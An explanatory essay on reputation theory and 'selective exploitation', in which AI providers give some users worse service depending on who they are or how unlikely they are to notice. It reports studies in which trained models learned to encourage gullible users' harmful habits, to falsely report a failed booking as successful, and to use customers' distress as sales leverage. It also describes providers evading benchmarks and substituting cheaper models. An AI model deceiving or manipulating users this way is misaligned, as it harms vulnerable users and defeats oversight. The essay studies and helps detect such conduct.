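# Selective exploitation when each AI user sees only their own history

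## One provider, millions of users, and what each of them can see

A company that runs an AI chatbot deals with millions of people at once, and each of them sees only their own conversations. The provider (that company, or an AI agent that deals with many people on its own behalf) can in principle see everyone's conversations. Economists have studied since the 1980s how sellers earn and keep a good reputation, and their central results assume that buyers know how the seller treated earlier buyers. Users of an AI service mostly lack that knowledge. This leaves room for selective exploitation, which means treating some users worse than the publicly expected standard, to the provider's gain, depending on who they are or how likely anyone is to notice.

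Suppose two people ask the same chatbot the same question, and one gets a careful answer while the other gets a sloppy one. The second may be dissatisfied, but she has no better answer to compare hers with, and the first has no reason to think anyone got a worse one. Something close to this happened to users of Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a fault sent some short requests to servers meant for very long ones, which made the answers worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted. Some users were affected much more than others because the routing was "sticky" and tended to send a user back to the same wrong server.

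That was an accident, not exploitation. Willison (2025) quotes the postmortem, including Anthropic's assurance that it never lowers model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. That may well be true, but no user could have checked it from their own chats. Many users had already complained that Claude was getting worse, and Anthropic admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

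Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is a better test of whether people notice, because the company varied the quality on purpose. Sixty-nine employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings in an office marketplace, which the company ran four times in parallel. In two of the runs, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the much weaker Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, and nobody knew which they had. When an item sold through Opus in one of these runs and through Haiku in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. The median price in the market was $12. The same broken folding bike sold for $65 with one agent and $38 with the other.

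Participants rated the fairness of the deals at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus had got them and 11 preferred what Haiku had. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in three. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and nobody lost money, since the trades they actually carried out came from a run in which every agent was Opus. Anthropic also had nothing to gain from the weaker agents. But the participants could compare outcomes across runs, which an ordinary user never can, and they still missed most of the disadvantage.

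### Long-run and short-run players

Repeated-game theory studies people or firms who face the same strategic situation again and again. A long-run player takes part in every round and weighs future profit against present profit, while a short-run player takes part once and cares only about that round. The discount factor δ measures the long-run player's patience. It is the weight the player puts on a dollar of profit in the next round relative to a dollar now, so a very patient player has a δ close to one.

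Someone who uses a chatbot every day cares about her future with the provider, but whether she counts as a short-run player in the theory depends on whether she can affect the provider's future. In *Maintaining a Reputation Against a Long-Lived Opponent*, Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues (1996) mention earlier work by Celentani and Pesendorfer on games between one large player and a continuum of small, long-lived ones. The small players care about the future but cannot influence the history that matters, so they act as if only the present counted. Similarly, taxpayers don't pay in the hope of lowering next year's rates.

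Being one small customer among millions does not by itself make someone a short-run user, because the provider also gains little by short-changing her. If a subscriber at $20 a month reliably noticed bad treatment and left, the provider would save a modest amount but lose all her later payments, which would often not be worth it. Even a daily user is short-run when the prospect of losing her does little to deter the provider. She may be unable to tell a lazy answer from a hard question, or she may pay a flat fee and cost about as much to serve as she brings in. Most individuals are short-run users in this sense, but a corporate client that runs its own tests and has a large contract up for renewal is not.

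### What a public record does to a seller

Dalkıran and Yüksel (2016), in *Stochastic Control Approach to Reputation Games*, give a small example of a firm and its customers that applies easily to an AI service. The provider chooses how much effort to put into its answers, and the user chooses between a premium and a basic plan without first seeing that effort. Each cell lists the provider's payoff first and the user's second.

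| | User takes premium plan | User takes basic plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Provider makes high effort** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Provider makes low effort** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Low effort earns the provider one unit more whatever the user does. The user wants the premium plan only if she thinks high effort is at least 50% likely. If they meet only once, the provider chooses low effort, and the user expects this and takes the basic plan. Each gets 1, though both would prefer the outcome in the top left cell.

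If every user can see what all earlier users got, users can choose the premium plan until the first lapse and the basic plan forever after. A provider that lapses then earns 3 once and 1 in every later round, while an honest one earns 2 in every round. Lapsing gains the provider one unit now and loses it one unit in every later round, so it does at least as well by staying honest whenever δ is at least one half. Users only have to read the record and act in their own interest; they don't have to punish the provider out of spite.

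Other outcomes are just as consistent with this argument. If everyone expects low effort for ever, that is also an equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing their own behaviour alone. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, greatly narrowed the range of outcomes by adding a little doubt about what sort of seller the buyers face. Buyers think the seller most likely maximises profit, but they allow a small chance that it is a commitment type, a seller that takes the same action whatever happens, and in particular one that always makes high effort. The seller's reputation is the probability that buyers give to that type. Under the resulting Fudenberg–Levine bound, a patient enough seller earns in every equilibrium nearly as much as if it could publicly bind itself to the fixed action it would most like buyers to count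 on, which in the table gives a payoff of 2.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, a set of lecture slides from MIT, gives a short proof, and the table makes it easy to follow. Say that users start out putting one chance in a thousand on the honest type, and that an ordinary profit-seeking provider simply copies what the honest type would do. A user who takes the basic plan must have thought the chance of high effort was a half or less. Then high effort arrives. By Bayes' rule the next user's belief in the honest type is

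new belief = old belief ÷ (probability that users had given to high effort),

and division by a half or less at least doubles it. Nine such surprises carry the belief from 0.001 past 0.5, and from then on every user takes the premium plan. So at most nine users can ever hold out, however many millions come along. At worst the provider earns nothing from the first nine and 2 from everybody after them, which averages to 2δ⁹. With δ at 0.99 that is about 1.83, and with δ at 0.999 it is 1.98. An impatient provider gets almost no guarantee, since at δ = 0.5 the figure is 0.004.

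The theorem guarantees only the seller's earnings, and users may do well or badly. Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, points out that the same model also has equilibria in which the seller rarely makes high effort and buyers end up no better off than if it treated them as badly as it could. Wolitzky also describes a later result by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson about buyers who see effort only through noisy signals. When a seller has a long good record, one more bad signal hardly changes anyone's mind, so the seller lapses now and then. These lapses continue and eventually destroy its reputation. Chatbot answers are also noisy signals, since a good system sometimes gives a bad answer. So even a fully public record would not keep a provider honest forever.

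### Three information structures

The doubling argument requires each user to see what happened to the users before her, and AI services do not meet this requirement. Levine and Fudenberg state at the outset that the seller's opponents play once "but observe all previous play". The simpler argument without commitment types has the same requirement. In *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990) say that such cooperation can arise "so long as each player is aware of all previous play".

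If users cannot see how earlier users were treated, the tenth user still puts the probability that the provider is the honest type at one in a thousand, and so does the ten-millionth. How the provider treats one user then has no effect on its reputation with the others. The provider's incentives therefore depend on how much users can see, and there are three cases to distinguish.

**When all histories are public**, every new user can look up how the provider treated every earlier user. The theorem assumes this condition. A bot that answers everyone in an open channel comes close to meeting it, but an ordinary chatbot does not.

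**Only summaries public.** Newcomers see only totals or averages. Pei gives the example of eBay, which disclosed how many positive and negative ratings a seller had received in the last six months but not when each one came in. Pei proves that in some games, even a count of very recent behaviour is enough to secure the seller's reward for honesty. *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (2020) shows that with other kinds of partial information, learning can be arbitrarily slow and reputation can fail even when buyers care only about the present. Summaries can also hide differences in how users are treated. If 98% of customers are content, the count looks the same whether the other 2% were unlucky or were all of one kind. Ratings also record only what the customer noticed, whereas Pei's counts record what the seller did. A newcomer to the office marketplace could not have told from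 ratings of 4.05 and 4.06 which agent to ask for.

**All histories private, with the provider alone holding the full log.** This is the usual case for a chatbot. Each user sees only her private history, the record of her own dealings, while the provider sees everybody's. Dalkıran and Yüksel call information "nested" when the long-run player knows everything the short-run players know and more. The buyers in their model still share one public stream of signals, but chatbot users cannot see each other's records, so only the provider can check whether one group gets worse answers than another. The provider may also control which records are kept. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) studies a patient player who can erase his own records, and finds that because of this power he can show what type he is only slowly and by giving up some of his payoff. The possibility that records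 were deleted therefore hurts even an honest provider.

Privacy can therefore hurt the provider. Users who see nothing and reason as the theory assumes will expect low effort and take the basic plan, so the provider gets 1 when a public record could have brought it close to 2. But privacy can also help the provider. In *Reputation in the Simultaneous Play of Multiple Opponents*, Fudenberg and Kreps (1987) compared a firm whose rivals watch all its contests with one whose rivals are "informationally isolated", each seeing only its own. They found that the firm does not necessarily prefer the first case, in which its reputation matters.

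Real chatbot users are rarely that suspicious. They form expectations from news coverage, friends and their own mostly decent experience, so a provider has a public reputation even though each user's history is private. At the table's payoffs, users keep taking the premium plan as long as they think high effort is at least 50% likely. A provider that could maintain that belief while giving low effort to one user in ten would average 2.1 per user, slightly more than the 2 it gets by giving everyone high effort.

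### Who decides how a user fares

The table treats the provider as one decision-maker with a plan, which fits the company reasonably well. Its managers choose which model serves which customers and how much computing power goes into an answer. They are also responsible for next year's profits, so a threat to the company's reputation gives them a reason to behave well.

A trained model, by contrast, may help one group of users less well than another because of its training, although nobody chose that. In the theory's terms, such a model is closer to a commitment type than to a strategic player, because the prospect of losing customers does not change its behavior. That behavior is not necessarily good, and can include worse answers for people who write in a certain way. Reputation can affect the model only through the company, which has to find the pattern before it can retrain. The misrouted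 requests of 2025 came from faulty infrastructure, not from training, but they show how long a company can overlook uneven service in its own logs.

Companies also replace their models periodically, and what users have learned about the old one may not hold for the new one. This uncertainty can even help sustain reputation effects. Wolitzky describes a result by Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson in which a small, constant chance that the seller's type changes makes these effects last in the long run, when they would otherwise disappear. That result also requires buyers who can observe the seller's record.

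The remaining possibility is an AI agent that trades on its own account. The agents in Project Deal bargained for the people they represented. Anthropic also mentions Project Vend, an earlier trial somewhat closer to this case, in which Claude ran a small business from the company's office. Whether such an agent would be a long-run player depends on details such as whether it remembers past deals and whether it will still be trading under the same name next year. An agent that can close its business and quickly open another under a new name has very little future business to lose, and a public record would do little to discipline it unless the record followed it to the new name.

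## What selective exploitation is and what it is not

Selective exploitation meets three conditions: a user gets worse service than people expect from publicly available information, the shortfall depends on the user's group or on the chance of being noticed, and the provider gains from it. For example, a company would meet all three if its homework chatbot saved computing costs by giving hasty answers to pupils whose parents never open the transcripts.

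In moral philosophy, to exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), philosophers disagree about what makes an advantage unfair. For questions about reputation, we can use the standard people expect of a provider in place of fairness, because a provider's reputation suffers only when people learn that it did worse than they thought.

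The entry retells an example from the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke that illustrates the difference. Locke saw nothing wrong with a merchant who sells corn at a high price in a town near famine, since that is the market price there. He did object to a seller who charges the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that normally costs 100. But the captain knows what he is paying. If the seller posted that price on the quay for all ships in distress, the price would still be unfair, but his reputation would already reflect it. Selective exploitation requires the public to expect something better, so some openly unfair conduct does not count.

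### Taking the conditions away one at a time

A provider that treats people very differently and profits from it is not selectively exploiting them if nobody gets less than the public expects. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the small model GPT-5.4 mini as the fallback for paying users who reach their limit on the larger GPT-5.4 Thinking. Free accounts get a smaller model by default in voice mode, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT*, a guide to the free plan. These price differences are disclosed, so people can find out about them before they sign up.

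Useful personalisation also involves no shortfall. A chatbot that explains a mortgage in simple words to a first-time buyer treats her differently than it would treat a banker, and may keep her as a customer by doing so, but she gets the help she wanted. A rough test is whether she would still want her answer if she saw the banker's answer beside it and knew why they differed.

Selective exploitation differs from a change that gives everybody less. The blogger ice-ice-bear (2026), writing about a later Anthropic postmortem, describes how a changed default for the computing effort behind each answer lowered quality. Most users never change the defaults, so a change like this affects nearly all of them together, and they can compare their experiences or remember the previous month's quality. Random error affects some users more than others, as the misrouted requests of 2025 did, but it doesn't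 select them for who they are or how little they notice. Errors can also favour the user. *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over* (Barlow, 2026) reports that a billing mistake by OpenAI at the launch of that model counted too little against paying users' allowances. After the correction, they could reach their limits up to 40% faster.

A provider can also deliberately cheat users at random. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies how to detect providers that sell access to one model but covertly answer with a cheaper one, including providers that make the substitution at random. Random substitution is dishonest but not selective. It will affect an inspector's test account as often as any other, whereas a provider that cheats selectively may never cheat that account.

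The remaining condition is that the exploiter gains. An employer who refuses to hire someone because of their race wrongs them, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it odd to say that the employer exploits them, since the employer gains no resources from the wrong. Unintended bias in a chatbot often brings the provider no gain either. If a model answers speakers of a dialect badly because its training data included little of that dialect, the provider may well lose customers.

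Neglect of a costly minority is harder to classify. Good answers in Welsh might cost more to develop than Welsh speakers would ever pay, so a provider saves money by not improving poor ones, and the harm clearly falls on a group. If the provider openly calls its Welsh version experimental, users don't expect much and there is no shortfall. If it advertises full support, knows that the answers are poor and keeps collecting Welsh subscriptions, it meets all three conditions, even if its conduct could also be called neglect.

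### Who the user is and who is watching

Worse treatment can depend on the user's group or on observability, the chance that someone will notice. A model that answers dialect speakers badly would do so even if a journalist read every chat. A provider that shortchanges only accounts that have never complained is reacting to the risk of being caught. Only this second kind is strategic in the reputational sense, because it varies with the danger to the provider's reputation. The clearest example is what Cai and colleagues call benchmark evasion, in which a provider sends known test questions to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one, so the same user can get either model depending on what she asks.

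Selection by group and selection by low observability often overlap. A provider may pick a group, such as children or people with few friends, precisely because its members rarely notice or complain. A rule that mentions only the group can therefore still select for low observability. To separate the two, a tester could keep the group fixed and change the chance of being noticed. She might write to a chatbot as a lonely person in every test conversation, but mention in half of them that her sister reads the transcripts. If the chatbot treats her better in that half, observability affects its behavior.

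*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) came fairly close to such a test. The researchers gave AI shop assistants a sales goal that the customer could not see. Some customers wrote that they had nobody to talk the decision through with, and others that they had family and friends. Across the nine open-source models combined, this difference did not affect how often the assistant used the customer's situation to push the sale, whereas distress and money worries did. So these models seem to respond more to need than to isolation. But the researchers counted only replies that used the stated situation as leverage, and would have missed a model that simply pushed harder when the customer was alone.

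### Four hard cases

Suppose a provider switches free users to a cheaper model at peak hours without telling them. The switch saves computing power and singles out free users, so the only question is whether they get less than the standard they expect. Free users know that they get less than subscribers do. But if the provider has told them which model they get, the unannounced switch gives them less than they expect.

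Disclosing a change in small print doesn't settle whether there was a shortfall, because a notice that hardly anyone reads does little to change what people expect, at least until the press picks it up. In December 2025, for example, OpenAI stopped automatically using a stronger reasoning model for harder questions from free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan. Free users could still select reasoning manually. The company disclosed the change in its release notes, where Wired spotted it, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI defaults free users to cheapest model to cut back on costs*.

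In August 2026, paying users made a similar complaint in a thread on OpenAI's forum titled *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*. They claimed that a mini model was answering them while the interface still showed the better one they had selected. Their claims are unverified. Someone replying on behalf of the company's team said that access to some models may be limited "based on account activity" even on a paid plan, but did not describe the checks. These may well target abuse, but users who don't know the criterion can't tell whether the company is checking for abuse or saving money on people who rarely complain.

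**A safety filter that fails only in very long conversations.** OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, then many messages later give an answer that goes against the safeguards. Before that admission, users had good reason to expect better, and people who talk to a chatbot for hours are a distinct group. But the failure earns the provider nothing obvious, so it looks like a defect rather than selective exploitation.

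It would become exploitation if the company had a remedy and held it back because long conversations were profitable. OpenAI later tested giving the model summaries of earlier warning signs, and reported in 2026 that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39%. In its internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between ordinary chats with and without the summaries. If those results hold up, the remedy does little harm to everyday quality, though they don't show how it affects the length of conversations.

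**Stricter refusals for users thought to be minors** depend on the user's group and probably benefit the provider by lowering its legal risk. But if the rule is public, a teenager who is refused an answer that an adult would get is treated as the public expects. An adult mistaken for a teenager gets less than she should, but this is an error rather than selective exploitation as long as she can correct it. The practice would become selective exploitation if the provider instead used its guess about age to relax protections for teenagers because they stay longer and seldom complain.

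**A companion app that presses only lonely users to stay.** This is probably the clearest of the four, if the provider earns more when users stay longer. People who download an app that promises a caring friend don't expect it to make them feel guilty for saying goodbye. A defender might call the behaviour personalisation, since lonely people may want longer conversations. That defence is much weaker for an app that plays on guilt than for one that is good company. Lonely users are also less likely to have someone at hand who would read the messages and object, so observability may partly explain why they are the ones pressed. It is unclear whether anyone at the company decided to press them.

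### Does exploitation need a chooser?

Suppose the company tested several goodbye messages and kept the one that raised average time in the app. All of the extra time came from lonely users, but nobody checked. On one view, the company made a bad mistake but exploited no one, because "exploitation" implies blame and people take advantage of others only knowingly. If knowledge weren't required, this view holds, every profitable accident would count as exploitation, including a routing fault that happened to send some users to cheaper servers. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) similarly uses intent to separate AI systems that manipulate people by chance from those that do so systematically. But its bar for intent is low, since a system meets it if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.

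Reputation theory also gives this view some support, because a trained model is not the strategic seller that the theory describes.

On the opposing view, the pattern is enough to count as selective exploitation, whoever or whatever produced it. The best evidence for this view comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which trained a small language model to win approval from simulated users. In one setting, the model played a therapist. A few users gave it good feedback when it encouraged their harmful habits, and their descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on it. Even when these were only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their habits while treating the rest properly, though nobody had told it to target anyone. In another setting, it learned to claim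 that a failed booking had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it.

The experiment used simulated users and an old model, so it is weak evidence of how often commercial training has this effect. It does show that training can produce selective treatment without anyone planning it. Whether the provider gains depends on whether approval keeps people subscribed. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) helps explain the result by distinguishing incentives from intent. A system will often have an incentive to influence people if its reward depends on what they do and it can influence them easily, whether or not it intends to.

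European law is closer to the second view, at least for the harms it covers. Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or socio-economic conditions. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* points out that the ban does not require intention, because it applies to systems with either the objective or the effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour. The distortion must also go beyond what the guidelines call "lawful persuasion", according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, and it must cause harm or be reasonably likely to. A slightly worse model at peak hours would be unlikely to qualify, and loneliness is not among the listed vulnerabilities.

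The second view seems to give a better definition, with one restriction. The provider's gain has to help explain why the treatment exists or why it continues. This excludes the routing fault that saved money by luck, as long as the company repairs it once it finds out. It includes the goodbye message, which the company kept because it raised the numbers. It also includes a defect that the company discovers, finds profitable and leaves in place, at which point someone has also chosen it.

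Intent still matters for blame. It also matters for deterrence, because the threat of a damaged reputation can deter a manager but not a trained model.

### What evidence would tell the cases apart

A shortfall is easiest to prove when the provider has made a public commitment. For example, using a cheaper model at peak hours would plainly break Anthropic's assurance about model quality. It is harder to prove that a switch took place, because a single answer can't show it and honest providers also change settings without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (2026) proposes a test that relies on a difference between the two: changed settings shift all the responses together, whereas a substitute model produces individual responses that look odd for the advertised model. The test uses 200 requests and aims to catch a provider that swaps the model on 10% of them. It did so at least 69% of the time in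 13 of 16 trial set-ups. To find out whether the swapping is selective, an investigator would have to repeat the test from accounts that belong to different groups and vary in how much they look like an inspector's.

Jiang and colleagues used matched pairs to test whether the assistant's behavior depends on the customer's group. Two customers send messages that differ in only one sentence, such as "I feel very anxious about this" or "I feel calm about this", and each message goes to the assistant both with and without its hidden sales goal. Suppose the goal raises the share of replies that use the customer's mood as leverage from 2% to 20% for anxious customers, and from 2% to 12% for calm ones. The rise is 18 points for anxious customers and 10 for calm ones, so the goal accounts for 8 points of extra pressure on the anxious customers. Subtracting one rise from the other removes the effect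 of ordinary salesmanship, which applies to both kinds of customer.

A provider's gain is a more likely explanation for the treatment if the treatment stops when the gain does. A cost-saving measure may vanish when servers are idle, whereas a bias caused by thin training data should persist at all hours. The direction of the errors is also informative. OpenAI corrected a billing mistake that had favoured its users, as any company would want to. If a provider fixed such mistakes within days but let mistakes that cost its users money stand for months, chance would be a poor explanation.

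Outsiders have the most trouble establishing whether there was a chooser. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to detect exploitation from the conversation alone. The classifiers still detected it fairly well when the business had told the assistant to hide its goal. But they scored between 53 and 61 at identifying whether a business goal lay behind a sales push, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Training that included examples of hidden goals raised the lower score to 84, so an outsider who knows what to look for can do better.

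The model's own reasoning is not reliable evidence of a choice either. When Williams and colleagues let their trained models reason in private, some of the reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but it mostly justified whatever the training had rewarded. The company's instructions to the model and product test results would be better evidence, especially if the results were broken down by type of user before someone decided to keep the change.

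## When treating an unobserved group worse pays

A manager who thinks of giving some users worse service than the public expects has to weigh extra profit now against the chance of a scandal later. Suppose the provider earns a profit of π in each period when it treats everyone properly, and G more when it exploits a particular group. In each period there is a probability q that the exploitation becomes publicly known and believed. The provider then has to stop, and from the next period on it loses a share λ of its profit. With the discount factor δ as the weight on next period's profit, exploitation pays if and only if

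G > δqλπ/(1 − δ).

### Where the condition comes from

Suppose a period is a month, with π = 100, G = 1 and δ = 0.99. These figures would fit a provider that has a hundred equally profitable groups of users and has found a way to double its profit on one of them.

An honest provider earns π = 100 each month and values each month's profit at δ = 0.99 times the previous month's, so the whole stream is worth π/(1 − δ) = 10,000 today. A scandal this month reduces profits only from next month on, which puts 9,900 at risk. The provider loses a share λ of that with probability q. One month of exploitation therefore brings in 1 and costs q × λ × 9,900 on average.

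The provider may intend to carry on for years, but the test stays the same. Write W for the value of staying honest, which is π/(1 − δ), and V for the value of exploiting the group until the scandal breaks. Then

V = π + G + δ[(1 − q)V + q(1 − λ)W].

The provider collects this month's profit and the extra gain. Next month it is either in the same position as before or, after a scandal, back to honest service with a smaller business. An honest provider has W = π + δW, and subtracting this from the line above gives

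V − W = G − δqλW + δ(1 − q)(V − W).

The last term is the same difference multiplied by a weight below one, so V is larger than W exactly when G is larger than δqλW. This assumes q stays constant. If evidence accumulates from month to month, a long campaign is riskier than a short one.

If exposure destroys the whole business (λ = 1), exploitation pays only when q, the monthly chance of exposure, is below 1/9,900, or about 0.01%. At that rate, exposure would take 825 years on average. If only the affected 1% of users leave (λ = 0.01), exploitation pays when q is below about 1%. At 1%, exposure would take a little over eight years on average. The table gives the highest q at which exploitation still pays, again for π = 100 and G = 1.

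| | Everyone leaves (λ = 1) | One in ten leaves (λ = 0.1) | Only the affected 1% leave (λ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **δ = 0.99** | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| **δ = 0.9** | 0.11% | 1.1% | 11% |
| **δ = 0.5** | 1% | 10% | anything short of certainty |

In the right-hand column, the provider only compares what it gains from the group with the risk of losing that group, so the other 99% of users don't affect its decision.

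The condition agrees with simpler cases that economists have worked out. In the premium-plan example, every lapse was visible (q = 1), and a lapse gained the provider 1 but then cut its profit from 2 to 1 (λ = ½). The condition gives the same result as before, that lapsing pays when δ is below one half. If every lapse is visible and drives all customers away, the condition becomes the one that the economists Cai and Obara give for a firm whose quality everyone can observe.

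### What moves each term

G is what the provider saves or earns on the group, minus what it loses when some members leave without knowing why. If G doubles, the provider can tolerate twice the chance of exposure.

The exposure probability q depends on whether users notice, talk and find people who believe them. Khachatryan and Lukyanov (2025), in *Entry Deterrence with Partial Reputation Spillovers*, analyse a similar problem. A chain store faces a possible competitor in one town and then another in a second town. It can fight the first with ruinous prices or let it in, and the second competitor hears what happened only with some probability. If the chain starts with a strong enough reputation for toughness, it fights when

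probability of being seen ≥ (what it saves by giving in) ÷ (what it loses if the second competitor enters).

This is the same comparison with two rounds and no discounting. The model is only an analogy, because it is about deterring competitors rather than treating customers well. But in both models, a higher chance of exposure doesn't improve conduct until it passes the threshold. A modest increase that stays below the threshold might therefore expose more bad treatment without reducing it.

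The reputational loss λ depends on how users who were treated well react. They may leave because they care about the victims or fear being next, and coordinated action by users can raise λ further. Their fear depends on what they learn about how the provider selected its victims. English speakers who learn that a provider gave worse answers in Welsh may conclude that they are safe, but most users have reason to worry if they learn that it gave worse answers to everyone who never complained.

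Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, measured something close to λ by looking at how share prices reacted when British regulators announced penalties for financial misconduct between 2001 and 2011. At that time the regulators kept an investigation secret until they had settled the penalty, so investors got all the news at once. The firms' reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines, but only when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors. When it had harmed outsiders, for example through money laundering, share prices did not react. The researchers also ruled out that the losses merely reflected the end of profits from the forbidden practice.

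Exploited chatbot users are customers, so these results suggest that λ can be substantial. But a loss of nine times a small fine can still be a small share of a company's value, and Armour and colleagues found smaller losses for larger firms. Their cases also began with a regulator that had already established the facts, so a few users' complaints about a chatbot would probably carry less weight.

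The discount factor δ includes the chance that there will be a next period. In Pei's model of a seller with a limited public record, for example, the game ends after each round with probability 1 − δ. A provider with a 5% chance of going out of business each month has an effective δ of 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94. With λ = 1, it can tolerate about six times as much risk of exposure as one that is sure to stay in business.

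A planned ending has a stronger effect. If a service will close in three months, only 294 of later profit is at stake instead of 9,900, and the tolerable risk rises from 0.01% to 0.34% a month. In the final month, no later profit is at stake. When a company replaces one model with another, this applies only if users blame the old model and forgive the company. A manager who expects to change jobs before a scandal breaks may also act as if δ were low, even though the company is patient.

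Profit growth helps users. If profits grow by half a percent a month, the provider has about twice as much to lose, so the tolerable risk halves. Even a company that currently loses money can have a lot at stake if it expects large profits later.

### Cheating in one market out of many

A large provider has more to lose than a small one, but it can also cheat in more ways. Cai and Obara (2009), in *Firm reputation and horizontal integration*, study a firm formed by merging sellers in separate markets, which can "deviate only in a subset of markets". Customers observe noisy signals of quality. In the firm's best equilibrium, they watch the average signal across all markets, and if it falls too low, either they all leave for good or the firm has to pay heavily to win them back.

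Size helps because a firm that cheats in one market risks losing customers in every market. Cai and Obara stress that this depends on customers everywhere understanding that the same firm makes all the decisions. Averaging across markets also reduces noise, since good and bad luck in different markets tend to cancel out.

However, a firm with a hundred markets that cheats in one of them moves the average by only a hundredth of what cheating everywhere would. Cai and Obara show that, under fairly mild conditions, a firm that can't profit from cheating in one market can't profit from cheating in several. Cheating in one market becomes harder to prevent as the firm grows. Customers could react to smaller drops in the average, but then honest firms would lose their reputations more often through bad luck.

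This is the closest formal model to selective exploitation. It assumes that all customers see signals from every market and leave together, so λ is 1 if the firm can't buy them back. A chatbot's users see much less and may not react at all to a problem in someone else's group.

### How little users need to see

Pei's main theorem shows that reputation can work even if buyers' memories are extremely short. Each buyer in the model sees only how many times the seller took each action in the last K rounds. As long as K is at least one, so that each buyer knows at least how the seller treated the previous buyer, a patient enough seller can secure nearly the full reward for honesty in every equilibrium.

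The theorem covers games that meet four conditions:

- High effort costs the seller something.
- The seller gains when buyers trust it.
- Buyers have more reason to trust when effort is high.
- High effort costs the seller less when buyers trust it.

The last condition is unusual. The premium-plan example narrowly fails to meet it, because effort costs the provider one unit whichever plan the user takes. Pei gives the example of a firm whose high-end product breaks down less often, which makes good customer service cheaper to provide.

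The proof relies on the fact that in these games a seller never gives up a clean record and later rebuilds it. To rebuild it, the seller would have to make an effort while buyers distrust it, which is when effort is expensive. A seller that finds this worthwhile would have found it even more worthwhile to keep up the effort earlier, while buyers still trusted it. (The full proof also has to account for how each action affects later profits.) So a profit-seeking seller lapses from a clean record at most once, and a buyer who sees a clean record can be fairly confident that the seller isn't about to lapse.

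Let h be the probability buyers initially assign to the seller being the honest type. A buyer who sees a full clean record puts the chance of a lapse at no more than (1 − δ)(1 − h)/h. If h is 0.1 and δ is 0.99, this bound is 9%. If h is 0.001, δ has to be about 0.9995 for the bound to fall to 50%, so users need more initial faith, or the provider needs more patience, for a clean record to reassure them.

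AI services may or may not meet the fourth condition. A trusting user might share her documents and explain what she wants, which makes a good answer cheaper to produce. But a shopping assistant that steers people towards expensive products earns more from those who follow its advice, so it loses more by being honest when users are trusting. Pei mentions an earlier model by Liu and Skrzypacz in which effort costs sellers more when buyers trust them, and buyers see the exact order of recent actions. Sellers in that model repeatedly build up a reputation and then exploit it.

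A longer record can even leave users worse off. Suppose users trust the provider only if they think good treatment is at least 80% likely. If they see fewer than five past actions, a patient provider treats people well almost all the time in every equilibrium. If they see five or more, there are also equilibria with regular lapses, and with a very long record up to about a fifth of all actions can be lapses. A user who sees one lapse among many good actions attributes it to the usual rate of lapses and still trusts the provider. A provider that exploits 2% of its users could stay well below that limit and keep users' trust.

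Seeing little of how other people are treated is very different from seeing none of it. When K is one, a buyer has a single piece of information, but it concerns someone else. A chatbot user has perhaps a thousand of her own conversations and none of anybody else's. Pei also studies buyers who learn only which broad category the seller's past actions fell into. If there is just one category, they learn nothing, as the chatbot user learns nothing about strangers. She could learn more about how the provider treats others from one stranger's transcript than from her entire own history, though under selective exploitation the stranger would have to be someone the provider treats badly.

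### Good names that wear out

The buyers in Pei's model see what the seller did with little or no error. When the evidence is noisier, reputations eventually wear out. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) proves this for any conduct that the seller would not choose if there were only one round, such as high effort in the premium-plan example.

Cripps and colleagues use the payoffs of that example. If effort produces a good answer 90% of the time and laziness produces one 60% of the time, and users know that the provider only seeks profit, then by their formula even a very patient provider earns at most 1.67 per round. It could earn 2 if it were able to commit to high effort. A small chance that the provider is the honest type raises its average close to 2, which Fudenberg and Levine had shown holds for noisy signals too. But this average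 is calculated at the start, and the effect is temporary.

Suppose a long good record has made users 99.9% sure that the provider is honest. They then get a bad answer, which a lazy provider would give four times as often as an honest one. Their confidence drops to 99.6%, and they keep the premium plan. The provider therefore gains one unit from the lapse and loses almost nothing. Over thousands of answers, though, repeated lapses raise the rate of bad answers slightly above the honest type's 10%, and users gradually work out which type of provider they have.

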